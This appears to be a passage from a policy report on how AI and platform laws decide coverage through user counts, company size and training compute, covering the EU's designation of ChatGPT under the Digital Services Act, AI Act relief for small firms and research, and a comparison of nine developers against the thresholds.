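Like a revenue test, a user-count test takes effect only after a lab has released a product. The best-developed user-count test is in the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 law on online platforms and search engines. In August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, used this test to bring OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, under the law's strictest rules.

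### From a published number to stricter duties

The process starts with a user count that the company publishes. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires online platforms and search engines to publish their average monthly users in the EU at least every six months. Each figure is an average over the previous six months, so it lags behind the current user count of a fast-growing service. A new service that gains 10 million users a month has 60 million in its sixth month, but its six-month average is 35 million.

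A service with an average of 45 million or more EU users, about a tenth of the EU's population, qualifies for designation as a very large online platform or search engine. The Commission must adjust the number if the population grows or shrinks by at least 5 percent, under the provision reproduced in legalblog.ie's *Large Platforms & Engines*. The threshold therefore keeps roughly the same meaning over time, unlike a fixed number of dollars or computing operations.

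A company that crosses the threshold faces the stricter duties only after the Commission adopts a decision. The Commission can rely on the company's figure, ask for more information or use any other information it has. The process can be quick. According to the General Court of the European Union in *Amazon EU Sàrl v European Commission* (2025), Amazon published a figure above 45 million for its online store on February 17, 2023. The Commission sent its preliminary findings five days later and designated the store on April 25.

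The duties begin four months after the Commission notifies the company. The provider must assess the systemic risks of its service, change the service where necessary to reduce them, and pay for a yearly independent audit. It must also give researchers access to some of its data, publish a repository of the advertisements it shows, set up an internal compliance department and pay the Commission a supervisory fee. The General Court of the European Union accepted that these duties may be expensive and may considerably affect how a company organizes its work.

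The Commission enforces the extra duties that come with designation. In May 2026, two years after designating the shopping platform Temu, it fined Temu €200 million for failing to assess the risks from illegal products, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026). A service can leave the strictest tier if its average user count stays below 45 million for a year. The Commission ended the designation of Stripchat, an adult video site, in May 2025, and the extra duties lapsed four months later.

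The DSA exempts micro and small firms from most of its additional rules for online platforms. These are firms with fewer than 50 employees and no more than €10 million in annual turnover or on their balance sheet. They don't have to publish their user numbers, but they must supply them if a regulator asks. The European Commission's web page *DSA* says platforms had to publish the numbers regardless of size, which is broader than the law's text.

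The exemption for small companies ends when the Commission designates a platform as very large, so a designated platform with 40 employees and 50 million users would have the same duties as Facebook. The exemption refers only to online platforms. Read literally, it would not excuse a small company from publishing user numbers for a chatbot that counts as a search engine.

### Ten months to designate ChatGPT

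OpenAI publishes a user count only for ChatGPT search, which looks up information on the web. The first two figures below come from The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU*, and the latest comes from OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*.

| Six months ending | Average monthly users of ChatGPT search in the EU |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | 11.2 million |
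| March 2025 | 41.3 million |
| September 2025 | 120.4 million |
| March 2026 | 159.1 million |
| September 2026 | 185.6 million |

The count for March 2025 was just below the threshold, and the next was more than two and a half times the threshold. Agence Europe's *With its 120 million monthly users, ChatGPT could be included in platforms* reported that OpenAI published the later count on October 22, 2025. A Commission spokesperson said the same day that ChatGPT could fall under the DSA but that officials had to analyze this case by case (Euronews, 2025).

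The Commission hoped to finish in the first quarter of 2026, according to Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform*, but it was still undecided in late April, when OpenAI published the 159 million figure. On August 31, it designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, a category that until then contained only Google Search and Microsoft's Bing (*Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*, press release IP/26/1772). It also designated Reddit, a discussion site, and Roblox, a gaming platform, as very large online platforms, which brought the total number of designated services to 28.

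OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, more than 14 months after it published a user figure far above the threshold. Amazon's user figure was also clearly high enough, but its designation took less than ten weeks. ChatGPT's took more than ten months because the Commission first had to decide whether the law covers that kind of service.

### Is a chatbot a search engine?

The DSA defines an online search engine as a service that lets users search "in principle, all websites" with a query on any subject and returns results in any format. The European Commission reasons that ChatGPT is a hybrid service that qualifies as a search engine because it responds to users' prompts, "including by searching the web".

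The case for treating ChatGPT as an online search engine is strong when it searches the web. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, point out that it finds current pages and links to them, and that people can make it their browser's default search engine. Some websites opt out, but the phrase "in principle" allows for that, and Google doesn't index the whole web either. They also cite a passage in the preamble of the EU's AI Act that describes a chatbot that searches websites and combines the results into a single answer as a possible online search engine.

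OpenAI has treated ChatGPT as subject to the DSA's general rules for search engines in its transparency reports since 2024, according to Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*. It published user numbers because of those rules.

The classification is harder to defend when ChatGPT answers from what it learned in training. Lorente and Gardhouse cite an estimate that it uses search for 46 percent of queries, so more than half don't involve any website. They argue that these answers serve the same purpose as search, and that the information stored in a model's parameters works somewhat like a search engine's index. This stretches the definition too far, because a language model running on a laptop without an internet connection would then be a search engine too, even though it can't search websites.

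Lorente and Gardhouse also consider ChatGPT partly an online platform, because users can build and share customized versions of it, called custom GPTs. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many people use these. The Commission designated ChatGPT only as a search engine, so it did not need that number.

Vermeulen and Lemoine write that the decision doesn't appear to separate ChatGPT's functions, but that it remains unclear whether the new duties cover ordinary chat. They compare ChatGPT to Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network and not for its private messages. The Commission similarly designated WhatsApp in January 2026 because 51.7 million people used Channels, a feature for broadcasting to followers.

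The duties may extend to ordinary chat, because OpenAI must assess the risks of its service "and its related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine think chat could be one of those systems. The risks that designated services must assess include harm to minors and to users' mental well-being, and a chatbot can cause both kinds of harm in a long private conversation without searching the web. Duties limited to search would miss the part of the product where such harm seems most likely. If the duties also cover chat, the published user count understates the number of people concerned, because it leaves out everyone who only chats.

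OpenAI will have to repeat the risk assessment every year and before it adds any function likely to have a critical impact on the risks. The law firm Slaughter and May expects this to be a bigger task for AI companies than for traditional platforms, because AI companies' models and features change quickly and the companies have little guidance to follow.

A chatbot can also come under the strictest rules because of the service it is part of. In January 2026, the Commission opened an investigation into Grok, xAI's chatbot, as a feature of the social network X. The Commission had designated X in 2023, so it did not need a separate count of Grok's users.

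### What counts as a user

The DSA sets its user threshold in "active recipients". For a search engine, these are people who submit a query and see the results, with or without an account. Under the preamble, a company should, where possible, count a person once even if they use both its website and its app, and it may leave out bots if it can identify them without extra tracking. But the law doesn't require companies to track individuals to count them, so someone who uses a service on a phone and a laptop without logging in may count as two users.

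Such details determine the outcome when a service is close to the threshold. Roblox declared 46.6 million users, so a count 4 percent lower would have kept it out of the strictest tier. The European Commission based all three designations in August on the companies' own declarations, and it cautions in its list of designated services that it has not necessarily endorsed the methods behind them, PPC Land notes.

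The first big dispute over counting users involved Zalando, an online fashion retailer based in Germany. Zalando sells its own stock and also lets other sellers use its site. The DSA covers only the second activity, because that is the only one in which Zalando hosts information from others. More than 83 million people used the site each month, but Zalando argued that only about 30 million of them counted, an estimate based on the other sellers' share of sales.

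The General Court, which hears challenges to the Commission's decisions, rejected Zalando's challenge in September 2025. Zalando showed the same product page whether it or another seller supplied the item, so it couldn't tell which visitors had seen other sellers' information. The Commission could therefore count all 83 million visitors, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court dismisses Zalando's appeal against the designation* (2025).

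This puts the burden of uncertainty on the company. The New York rule mentioned earlier, by contrast, let firms decide for themselves whether it covered them, so a firm that was unsure could do nothing. The ruling also gives companies with mixed services a reason to keep separate records. OpenAI could report its search users separately, but if it had been unable to, the same reasoning would probably have let the Commission count all ChatGPT users.

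A week later, the General Court ruled on the supervisory fee, which also depends on user numbers. The Commission divides its supervision costs among the designated services in proportion to their users, and it collected €54.8 million in 2025, according to its *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026). For the 2023 fees, it applied a common method to data from two market research firms, Sensor Tower and Similarweb. It didn't use the companies' own figures because their methods differed and some data was missing.

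Meta and TikTok challenged their fees and won on procedural grounds. The General Court of the European Union held in *TikTok Technology Ltd v European Commission* (2025) that the Commission could use a common method and outside data, but should have set out the method in a delegated act instead of attaching it to individual fee decisions. A delegated act is a type of regulation that the European Parliament and the member states' governments can block. The court annulled the decisions but left the fees in place for up to a year after the judgment becomes final, so that the Commission can correct the mistake.

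The judges also held that "active recipients" must mean the same thing throughout the DSA. That could matter more for AI services than the fees do, because a counting method can be suitable for dividing costs but not for deciding designation. If a method overstated every service's users by 20 percent, each service's share of the costs would stay the same, but a service with 40 million real users would appear to have 48 million and qualify for designation.

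*Meta, TikTok win on DSA fees; EU judges leave methodology dispute unresolved* (Tar and Newman, 2025) reports that the rulings did not settle whether relying on outside data is fair. As of August 2026, there was still no clear official method for counting users. *EU platform user-counting rules create legal uncertainty beyond Big Tech* (Brandstätter, 2026) says this could determine whether smaller and hybrid services cross the threshold. Zalando complained to heise online (*Classification as VLOP*) that without a common method, the Commission applies the law inconsistently.

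The DSA caps the supervisory fee at 0.05 percent of the provider's worldwide net income, so a company that makes a loss pays nothing, however many users it has. Many AI developers lose money, so profitable companies may end up paying for these developers' supervision.

Amazon challenged the threshold itself, arguing that online shops don't create systemic risks and that the duties violated its freedom to conduct a business. The General Court dismissed the case in November 2025. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Amazon's action against the Commission's decision designating the platform Amazon Store* (2025), the General Court found that distinguishing platforms by user count is neither arbitrary nor manifestly inappropriate, because platforms above the threshold may expose many people to illegal content. Since the court gives legislators broad discretion, the ruling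 shows that the threshold is lawful but not that it is well chosen.

None of these rulings is final. Zalando appealed in November 2025, and both fee judgments are also under appeal. Tar (2026), in *Amazon appeals EU court ruling upholding most stringent digital law obligations*, reported Amazon's appeal in February.

### User counts in AI laws

Several laws and draft rules written specifically for AI also count users, with much lower thresholds.

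| Rule | What it counts | Threshold | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Annex XIII | Registered business users established in the EU | 10,000 | Presumption that the model has a high impact on the EU market |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act, enforcement decree | Average daily users in South Korea over three months | 1 million | A foreign company must appoint a local representative |
| China's draft rules on human-like chatbots, December 2025 | Registered users *or* monthly active users | 1 million *or* 100,000 | Security assessment |
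| California's AI Transparency Act (SB 942) | Monthly visitors or users | More than 1 million | Tools for identifying AI-generated images, video and audio |

The AI Act's figure has the smallest effect by itself. A model that reaches 10,000 business users is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market because of its reach, but it doesn't automatically come under the act's strictest rules. The Commission weighs this presumption with other evidence before it designates a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations. It also considers the number of registered end users, but the annex sets no figure for it.

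Counting businesses makes sense for a model that other companies build into their products. Suppose 100 companies each run an app on the same model, and each app has 2 million users. The model reaches up to 200 million people, but no app comes near the DSA's threshold. A business count would at least include the 100 companies, though it would count a dentist's office and a bank with 40 million customers as one user each.

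South Korea uses its user count to make foreign AI companies reachable. Its AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. Under the Act's decree, an AI company with no address or office in the country must appoint a representative there if it meets any one of three thresholds: 1 million daily users, 1 trillion won in total yearly revenue, or 10 billion won in revenue from AI services. A company can therefore qualify through the users of a free chatbot or the sales of an expensive business product. Because the duty is light, covering a few companies unnecessarily does little harm.

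South Korea's daily-user threshold is much higher than California's monthly-user threshold, although the table shows the same number for both. If the average user opens an app on six days out of 30, an app with 1 million daily users has 5 million monthly users.

China's draft sets by far the lowest threshold, relative to population, of those that count individual people. It covers services that imitate a human personality and interact with users emotionally, such as companion chatbots. A provider would have to carry out a security assessment and send it to the provincial internet regulator once it had 100,000 monthly users, or about one in 14,000 people in China. Providers of any size would also need an assessment when they launched such a service, so the user threshold adds a second check rather than exempting small firms.

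California's act covers anyone who produces a generative AI system that is publicly accessible in the state and has more than 1 million monthly visitors or users. They must provide a free tool for checking whether their system made an image, video or audio clip, and they must embed hidden information about origin in the content it makes. The act doesn't specify whether the million users must be in California, how to count them, or over how many months. A system that passes a million users in a single month could arguably be covered. A developer that licenses its system to another company must also require that company to keep the system's ability to label what it makes.

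These thresholds differ so much partly because they trigger different duties. Labeling AI-generated images costs little per user and is most useful if nearly every popular generator does it, which is a reason for a low threshold. A high threshold is easier to defend for the DSA, which requires a yearly audit and a compliance department.

### Where reach is a good proxy

The number of users is a good measure when each additional user adds to the expected harm. If a fault in a chatbot seriously harms one user in 100,000, it harms 450 people at a service with 45 million users and 10 people at a service with 1 million. Bradford's formula describes this situation if users replace sales. Revenue would be a worse measure, because a free chatbot can reach a large share of the population before it earns much.

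Reach also matters for effects on society as a whole. A chatbot that gives slightly biased answers about an election can affect the result only if many voters use it. But harm per user also varies, which a user count doesn't measure. A companion chatbot on which 200,000 lonely teenagers depend may be more harmful than a recipe assistant with 20 million users. China's draft addresses this by setting a separate, low threshold for one type of service, which seems better than a single threshold for all services.

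User counts are a poor guide to the risk of catastrophic misuse, because one capable model with weak safeguards is enough to enable it, regardless of how many people use the model. A larger service probably has more malicious users, but its size doesn't show what the model could help them do.

A model that a lab uses only internally has no users in the sense of these laws, so a user-count test can't cover a lab that doesn't release its models, however users are counted. A revenue test has the same gap, but a legislature can close it by measuring spending instead.

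Developers who release downloadable weights can't count the people who run the model on their own computers. Download numbers are a weak substitute, because a hosting company may serve millions of people from one download, while other downloads may never be used. A user-count law can apply to the hosting company if its service becomes big enough, but that company didn't train the model and may know little about its dangers. The developer does know about them, but may not run a service whose users can be counted.

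The AI Act's preamble doesn't treat a user-count law as a full substitute for a model-based one. If a designated platform or search engine has an AI model built in, regulators should presume that managing risks under the DSA also satisfies the corresponding duties of the AI Act. The presumption fails if the model poses significant systemic risks that the DSA doesn't cover. Help with building weapons and loss of control over a model are the obvious candidates, since neither depends on how many people in the EU use ChatGPT to search the web.

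## Lighter rules for small firms and for research

The EU's AI Act rarely uses company size to decide who is covered. Small firms have most of the same duties as large ones but can carry out some of them more cheaply. California's revenue test, by contrast, exempts small frontier developers from writing a safety framework.

A full exemption saves a firm the whole cost of a duty, but officials lose the information the duty would have produced. A lighter duty saves the firm less, but officials still get some information. It also gives small firms less reason to avoid growing. If a duty costs large firms €500,000 a year and small firms €300,000, a firm that outgrows the small class pays €200,000 more a year. If small firms were exempt, it would pay €500,000 more.

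### What small firms get

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on July 27, 2026, amended the AI Act to extend several kinds of relief for SMEs (small and medium-sized enterprises) to small mid-caps, the next size class up. Most of the relief concerns high-risk AI systems, which are used in sensitive areas such as hiring, education and credit scoring, or as safety components in certain regulated products, such as lifts.

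| Relief | SMEs | Small mid-caps |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | A simplified official form | The same form |
| Quality management | In proportion to the firm's size, with some elements simplified if the firm has no partner or linked companies | In proportion to the firm's size |
| Regulatory sandboxes | Priority in national sandboxes and in any EU-level one | Priority in any EU-level one |
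| Maximum fines | The lower of two limits, for all violations | The lower of two limits, except for banned practices |

The simplified form must still cover every element of the full documentation, but the outside bodies that assess high-risk systems must accept it. A quality management system is the written procedures a company uses to make sure its products comply. A small firm's procedures can be simpler, but the regulation requires the same rigor and level of protection for everyone.

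A regulatory sandbox is a supervised program in which a company can develop and test a system before release. Each member state must have at least one running by August 2, 2027, and the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees the act, may set up another for the whole EU. The amendment gives small mid-caps priority access only to the EU-level sandbox, and the article that gives SMEs priority in national sandboxes is unchanged. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists priority access among the benefits for small mid-caps without distinguishing between national and EU-level sandboxes.

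The change to fines could be worth the most. For most violations of the high-risk rules, the limit is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For SMEs and small mid-caps, it is whichever is lower. A small mid-cap with €100 million in turnover therefore risks at most €3 million instead of €15 million. If it sells a system for a banned purpose, such as making fake sexual images of real people, its limit is still €35 million, while an SME's would be 7 percent of its turnover.

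Read literally, the act's formula sets the maximum fine for an SME with no turnover at zero, because the fine cannot exceed 3 percent of turnover. Regulators could still order the firm to withdraw its system.

### Who counts as small

The AI Act takes its size limits for micro, small and medium-sized enterprises from the European Commission's *Commission Recommendation of 6 May 2003* (2003), and those for small mid-caps from the Commission's *Annex to the Commission Recommendation on the definition of small mid-cap enterprises* (2025).

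| Class | Staff | Annual turnover | Balance sheet total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micro | Fewer than 10 | Up to €2 million | Up to €2 million |
| Small | Fewer than 50 | Up to €10 million | Up to €10 million |
| Medium | Fewer than 250 | Up to €50 million | Up to €43 million |
| Small mid-cap | Fewer than 750 | Up to €150 million | Up to €129 million |

SMEs are micro, small and medium firms. A firm must meet the staff limit but only one of the two financial limits. The recitals of the 2025 recommendation, reproduced in Europalov's *Kommisjonsrekommandasjon (EU) 2025/1099 av 21. mai 2025 om definisjonen av små midcap-bedrifter*, explain that turnover alone would be a poor measure because trading and distribution companies naturally have higher turnover than manufacturers.

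Published accounts of the small mid-cap limits disagree. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission adopted recommendation (EU) 2025/1099 on definition of small mid-cap enterprises* gives 1,500 employees and €300 million in turnover, which doesn't match the official text. Other reports give 1,000 employees and €200 million, but those limits belong to a different package of laws, on subjects such as data protection and batteries. The compromise text in the Council of the European Union's *Omnibus IV* (2026) sets them, along with a balance sheet limit of €172 million. The European Parliament approved that package on November 24, 2026, and the Council still had to adopt it formally, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Imprese*.

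Once the package takes effect, a company with 800 employees could be a small mid-cap under data protection law and a large company under the AI Act. Under the compromise text, the Commission would report within five years on whether to harmonize the definitions further.

The choice between the two financial limits matters a great deal for AI labs because money from investors adds to a lab's balance sheet but not to its turnover. The lab in the earlier timeline, with $3 billion from investors and no sales, would be an SME as long as it had fewer than 250 employees.

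The lab would also remain an SME for some time after it began selling, because a firm normally loses that status only after exceeding the limits for two consecutive accounting periods. The lab exceeds them in 2027 and 2028, so it remains an SME until it closes its 2028 accounts. It would enter the upper tier of the American state laws at almost the same time.

### How to count owners and subsidiaries

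The staff and financial figures include those of closely connected companies. If another company holds at least 25 percent of a firm's capital or votes without controlling it, the two are partner enterprises, and the firm adds a share of the other company's figures equal to the stake. If one company controls the other, usually through a majority of the votes, they are linked enterprises, and the firm adds all of the other's figures. The firm adds nothing for stakes below 25 percent.

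Suppose a manufacturer with 1,000 employees and €300 million in turnover buys part of a developer with 200 employees and €30 million in turnover. Each company's balance sheet is about as large as its turnover.

| Owner and stake | Staff counted | Turnover counted | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer, 20 percent | 200 | €30 million | SME |
| Manufacturer, 30 percent | 500 | €120 million | Small mid-cap |
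| Manufacturer, 60 percent | 1,200 | €330 million | Large |
| Venture capital fund, 30 percent | 200 | €30 million | SME |

The last row reflects an exception for certain investors, including venture capital companies, universities and nonprofit research centers. They can hold 25 percent or more of a firm without becoming partners, provided they don't control it. Under the small mid-cap definition, even a fund that controls the firm doesn't count as linked if it keeps separate accounts and has a plan for selling its stake. A startup controlled by such a fund may therefore be too big to be an SME, because the fund's other companies count toward its size, but still qualify as a small mid-cap, because that definition excludes them.

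These rules are more precise about ownership stakes than the state laws' definition of affiliates. They also account, at least partly, for influential minority owners. But they let a firm take a venture capital fund's money and still count as small, which makes sense for a business subsidy program but much less for a rule about who can afford a safety test.

### Models above 10^25 operations

These size classes don't affect how the AI Act classifies general-purpose models, its term for models that can perform a wide range of tasks. The act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities, and so poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A startup with 30 employees that trains such a model has the same heavier duties as Google.

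The provider has to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. It can argue that its model is an exception, but only because of the model's characteristics, not the company's size. The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act as technology improves, whereas officials could raise the FRONTIER Act's thresholds but not lower them.

A well-funded SME could cross the threshold of 10^25 operations. On H100s at the earlier price of $2 an hour, a run of that size costs about $14 million, a tenth of the cost of reaching the American states' threshold.

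The lower limits on fines for SMEs don't apply to general-purpose models either. The European Commission's *Article 101*, a page on the act's penalties, puts the maximum at 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. An SME with €5 million in turnover could therefore be fined three times its annual sales, although the Commission can choose a smaller fine. For most high-risk violations, its limit would be €150,000.

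The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025 on how providers can meet their duties, offers smaller firms some relief. Under its safety and security chapter, SMEs and small mid-caps should be able to comply in simpler ways, such as being exempt from some reporting commitments. Small signatories can also ask the AI Office for help with the code's requirements on independent external evaluation. They still have to assess the same systemic risks as other signatories, including the risks that a model helps with weapons or that people lose control of it.

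This division is sensible because a two-page progress report from a small firm gives officials most of what they need, whereas half an evaluation might miss a dangerous ability. But the code doesn't specify exactly how much simpler a small provider's compliance may be. Providers can use an approved code to demonstrate compliance, but the European Union notes in its 2026 amendment that codes have limited legal effect and create no presumption of conformity. A startup therefore can't be sure that its simplified version is enough.

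### Mistral as a test

Mistral, a French developer founded in 2023, is the company people most often mean when they ask whether a European challenger can compete under EU rules. It raised €1.7 billion in September 2025, mainly from the Dutch chip equipment maker ASML, and its annualized revenue had passed $400 million by February 2026.

ASML's stake in Mistral is about 11 percent, so none of ASML's more than 40,000 employees count toward Mistral's size. If the stake were 30 percent, at least 12,000 of them would count, and Mistral would be far above every staff limit. On its own figures, Mistral has outgrown the SME class. A full year of revenue at February's rate would also put it above the €150 million limit for small mid-caps, and its cash alone probably exceeds their €129 million balance sheet limit. The two-year rule could let it keep small mid-cap status for a while if its headcount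 is low enough.

But that status would help Mistral only with high-risk systems and with a few of the code's reporting commitments. What determines its heavier duties is the training compute of its models. Mistral Large 3, released in December 2025, uses 41 billion of its parameters for each piece of text it processes. A common estimate puts training compute at six operations per active parameter per token, a token being a word or part of a word:

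6 × 41 billion × number of tokens = training compute

On this estimate, the model would cross 10^25 operations at about 41 trillion tokens. Mistral didn't announce how many it used, so outsiders can't tell from the parameter count alone whether the model crossed that threshold. The size of the company that trained the model doesn't affect whether it did.

Mistral signed the Code of Practice in July 2025, when it was much smaller. This is some evidence that a company well below the scale of the American leaders considered the duties manageable, though it doesn't prove that they cost little to meet.

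### Research and open-source models in the AI Act

The act treats research differently from small business. It leaves some research outside the law altogether, whatever the size of the organization doing it.

The EU AI Act excludes AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. The text reproduced by Hannes Snellman also excludes their output. A second exclusion covers research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market or goes into service. *Recital 25* of the preamble, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives the freedom of science and the need not to hold back research as reasons for both exclusions. The act's definition of a general-purpose model, quoted in Springlex's *Article 2 Scope*, also leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before their release.

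These exclusions depend on purpose and timing. A university that trains a model only to study how language models learn is outside the act, even if the model is large. If the university then offers the model to the public as a chatbot, research is no longer the sole purpose. The exclusion for work before release covers a company preparing a commercial product until the product goes on sale. It doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, such as running a hiring system on real applicants.

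The exclusion also doesn't cover a commercial system that a laboratory uses in an experiment. The system remains subject to the act because its maker didn't develop it solely for research, according to the same recital on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

The scientific exclusion is hard to apply when a developer keeps a powerful model for internal use. If its staff use the model for everyday work such as customer support, the developer has arguably put it into service, and research is not the model's only purpose. But if they use it only to develop better AI, the developer could claim the exclusion. If that claim succeeded, some of the most worrying uses of AI, such as systems that design their own successors, would fall outside the law. A court might decide that commercial product development isn't science, but it's unclear whether the phrase "scientific research and development" covers it.

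Developers of open-source models receive a partial exemption. If anyone can freely use, change and share a model, and its developer publishes its parameters and basic information about it, the developer needn't prepare technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model. The developer still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. The exemption doesn't apply if the model poses systemic risk, so publishing a model trained with more than 10^25 operations doesn't reduce its developer's duties.

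Suppliers of parts for a high-risk system must agree in writing to give its maker the information and assistance it needs to comply. A related exemption frees suppliers of open-source tools and components from this requirement unless they supply a general-purpose model. The exception for models is reasonable, since the builder of a hiring tool can inspect an open-source spreadsheet library but can't work out how someone else trained a language model.

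### Universities in New York and California

New York's exclusion for academic research applies to accredited colleges and universities. It was in the RAISE Act as Hochul signed it, and it remained after the March 2026 amendment, according to Morrison Foerster.

The exclusion applies to universities only when they are doing academic research, so a university that sold access to a frontier model would have trouble claiming it. Under the original act, if a company acquired all rights to a university's model and the university kept none, the company became responsible for the model. Without such a rule, a startup could have a university lab train its model, then take over a frontier model for which nobody had yet owed any duties.

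SB 53 has no equivalent exclusion, and its revenue test would produce odd results for universities. Stanford University takes in billions of dollars a year from tuition, hospitals and other sources. If it trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, it would probably count as a large frontier developer immediately, while a private lab with $3 billion from investors would not.

California's law makes some allowance for research. Giving a model to others mainly so that they can help develop or evaluate it doesn't count as deployment, so sharing a model with outside safety researchers doesn't trigger a transparency report. The law also provides for planning CalCompute, a public computing cluster meant partly for researchers. The cluster would help academics with the cost of computing, which is a far bigger obstacle for them than the cost of compliance.

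Neither state's choice affects much research at present. Academic departments can't afford a run of 10^26 operations, so the American thresholds already leave out nearly all academic work, even without an explicit exemption. New York's exclusion would matter mainly if frontier training became much cheaper, or if a government or company paid a university to do it. In the second case, it is hard to see why the model would need less scrutiny.

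### Too little relief or too much

Small developers' main complaint is that the EU's relief doesn't reduce their largest costs. ACT (2026), a trade association of small technology companies, welcomes the simpler documents but objects that the amendment doesn't ease the duties for general-purpose models. It cites Commission estimates that compliance for a single high-risk product costs hundreds of thousands of euros. The amendment delays the high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028 but does not reduce that cost. ACT also wants more templates and practical tools, and warns that too few approved bodies exist to assess all the high-risk products coming.

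The complaint about cost is strongest for the smallest firms. If compliance costs €300,000, that is 15 percent of turnover for a firm with annual sales of €2 million, but 0.2 percent for a small mid-cap at the turnover limit. Yet both get the same simplified form. Ready-made documents and a quick answer from a regulator would probably help the smaller firm more than a higher size limit would.

The complaint about general-purpose models is weaker. A company that builds an app on someone else's model usually doesn't become that model's provider, so it doesn't take on the provider's duties. A small company that trains its own model above 10^25 operations has those duties because of what the model might do. It can reasonably ask for cheaper paperwork, but not to skip the evaluation.

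Others worry that the relief covers firms that are too large. SMEunited, which represents crafts and small businesses, warned the Commission in May 2025 that the small mid-cap class must not harm smaller firms or compromise the funding reserved for them, according to *EU revises enterprise categories, SMEunited fears repercussions for SMEs* (La Rocca, 2025). Sandboxes carry the same risk. If places are scarce and both firms have priority, a firm with 700 employees can spare staff to apply more easily than a firm with 7.

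A wealthy lab with few employees and no sales is an even odder beneficiary of the lighter rules, because it can easily pay for full documentation. Requiring firms to meet both financial limits would exclude it, but would also exclude some retailers with high turnover and few assets. Including the lab does little harm under the AI Act, because the lab gets only a shorter form and lower fines for high-risk systems, which it may not make, and keeps every duty that applies to a model trained with more than 10^25 operations. If a legislature used the same size classes for a full exemption, the lab could train a frontier model without any obligations under that law.

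## The same developers under each test

Nine developers, eight real and one invented, are enough to show where the thresholds give different results. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta are the large American companies, and Mistral is a French competitor. Moonshot AI is a Chinese lab that publishes its Kimi models for anyone to download. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, has no known sales but was valued at $32 billion, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. Apertus is an open model that two Swiss universities and the Swiss national supercomputing centre released in September 2025. Halden, the invented developer, is a government laboratory with a budget of $1.5 billion a year, no customers and a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations.

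### The figures

Anthropic is the easiest to place because it filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a company profile that draws on the filing, gives revenue of $4.6 billion for 2025 and $33.2 billion for the first nine months of 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter alone. That quarter's revenue is more than three times what the FRONTIER Act's top tier requires over three years.

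Anthropic's AI spending is harder to work out, because the $18.8 billion in compute and infrastructure expense in its filing for the nine months covers serving customers as well as developing models, and only development counts under the bill. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, cites press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training in 2025. To reach the top tier's $10 billion, it would need another $5.9 billion, or 31 percent of its 2026 compute expense. By Epoch AI's figures, training made up about 60 percent of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025, so the company very probably reaches the threshold even before counting salaries.

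OpenAI publishes less, but *Anthropic's S-1*, from the investment site Augment, cites a report that OpenAI had roughly $5.7 billion in revenue in the first quarter of 2026. OpenAI also seems to regard itself as covered by the state laws. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) notes that OpenAI released a governance framework written expressly to match them.

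Training compute is the weakest part of the evidence. Developers rarely disclose it, so Epoch AI estimates it from a model's size and training data, from the hardware and training time or, failing those, from test scores. Estimates from test scores were off by a factor of 2.2 on average when Epoch AI checked them against models whose compute was known. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, for example, used 7.9 × 10^24 operations, but the estimate from its test scores was 1.5 × 10^25, which would wrongly put it above the EU's threshold.

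The figures for Moonshot and Apertus are rough estimates. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. If it uses 3 percent of them for each token, a common proportion in models of this type, the earlier formula gives 6 × 84 billion operations per token. The model would then cross 10^25 operations at about 20 trillion tokens, an ordinary amount of data for a large model, and 10^26 at about 200 trillion, which would be extraordinary. Heavy reinforcement learning could add to the total compute. The larger version of Apertus has 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which took about 6.3 × 10^24 operations.

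| Developer | Revenue | AI development spending | Largest training run with an estimate | EU users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | More than $100 billion a year | Unknown, certainly billions | 5 × 10^25 (Gemini 1.0 Ultra); later models unknown | Google Search is above 45 million |
| OpenAI | About $5.7 billion, first quarter of 2026 (press report) | Unknown, certainly billions | 6.4 × 10^25 (GPT-4.5); later models unknown | 185.6 million for ChatGPT search, September 2026 |
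| Anthropic | $33.2 billion, January to September 2026 | $4.1 billion on training in 2025 (press report) | 1.5 × 10^26 (Claude Opus 4, speculative) | Unknown |
| Meta | More than $100 billion a year | Unknown, certainly billions | 5.2 × 10^25 (Llama 4 Behemoth, preliminary); later models unknown | Facebook is above 45 million |
| Mistral | More than $400 million, annualized, February 2026 | Unknown | 2.1 × 10^25 (Mistral Large 2) | Unknown |
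| Moonshot | Unknown | Unknown | Probably between 10^25 and 10^26 (Kimi K3) | Unknown |
| Safe Superintelligence | None known | Unknown | Unknown | None known |
| Apertus | No known sales | About $9 million for the final run, at $2 per GPU-hour | 6.3 × 10^24 | Unknown |
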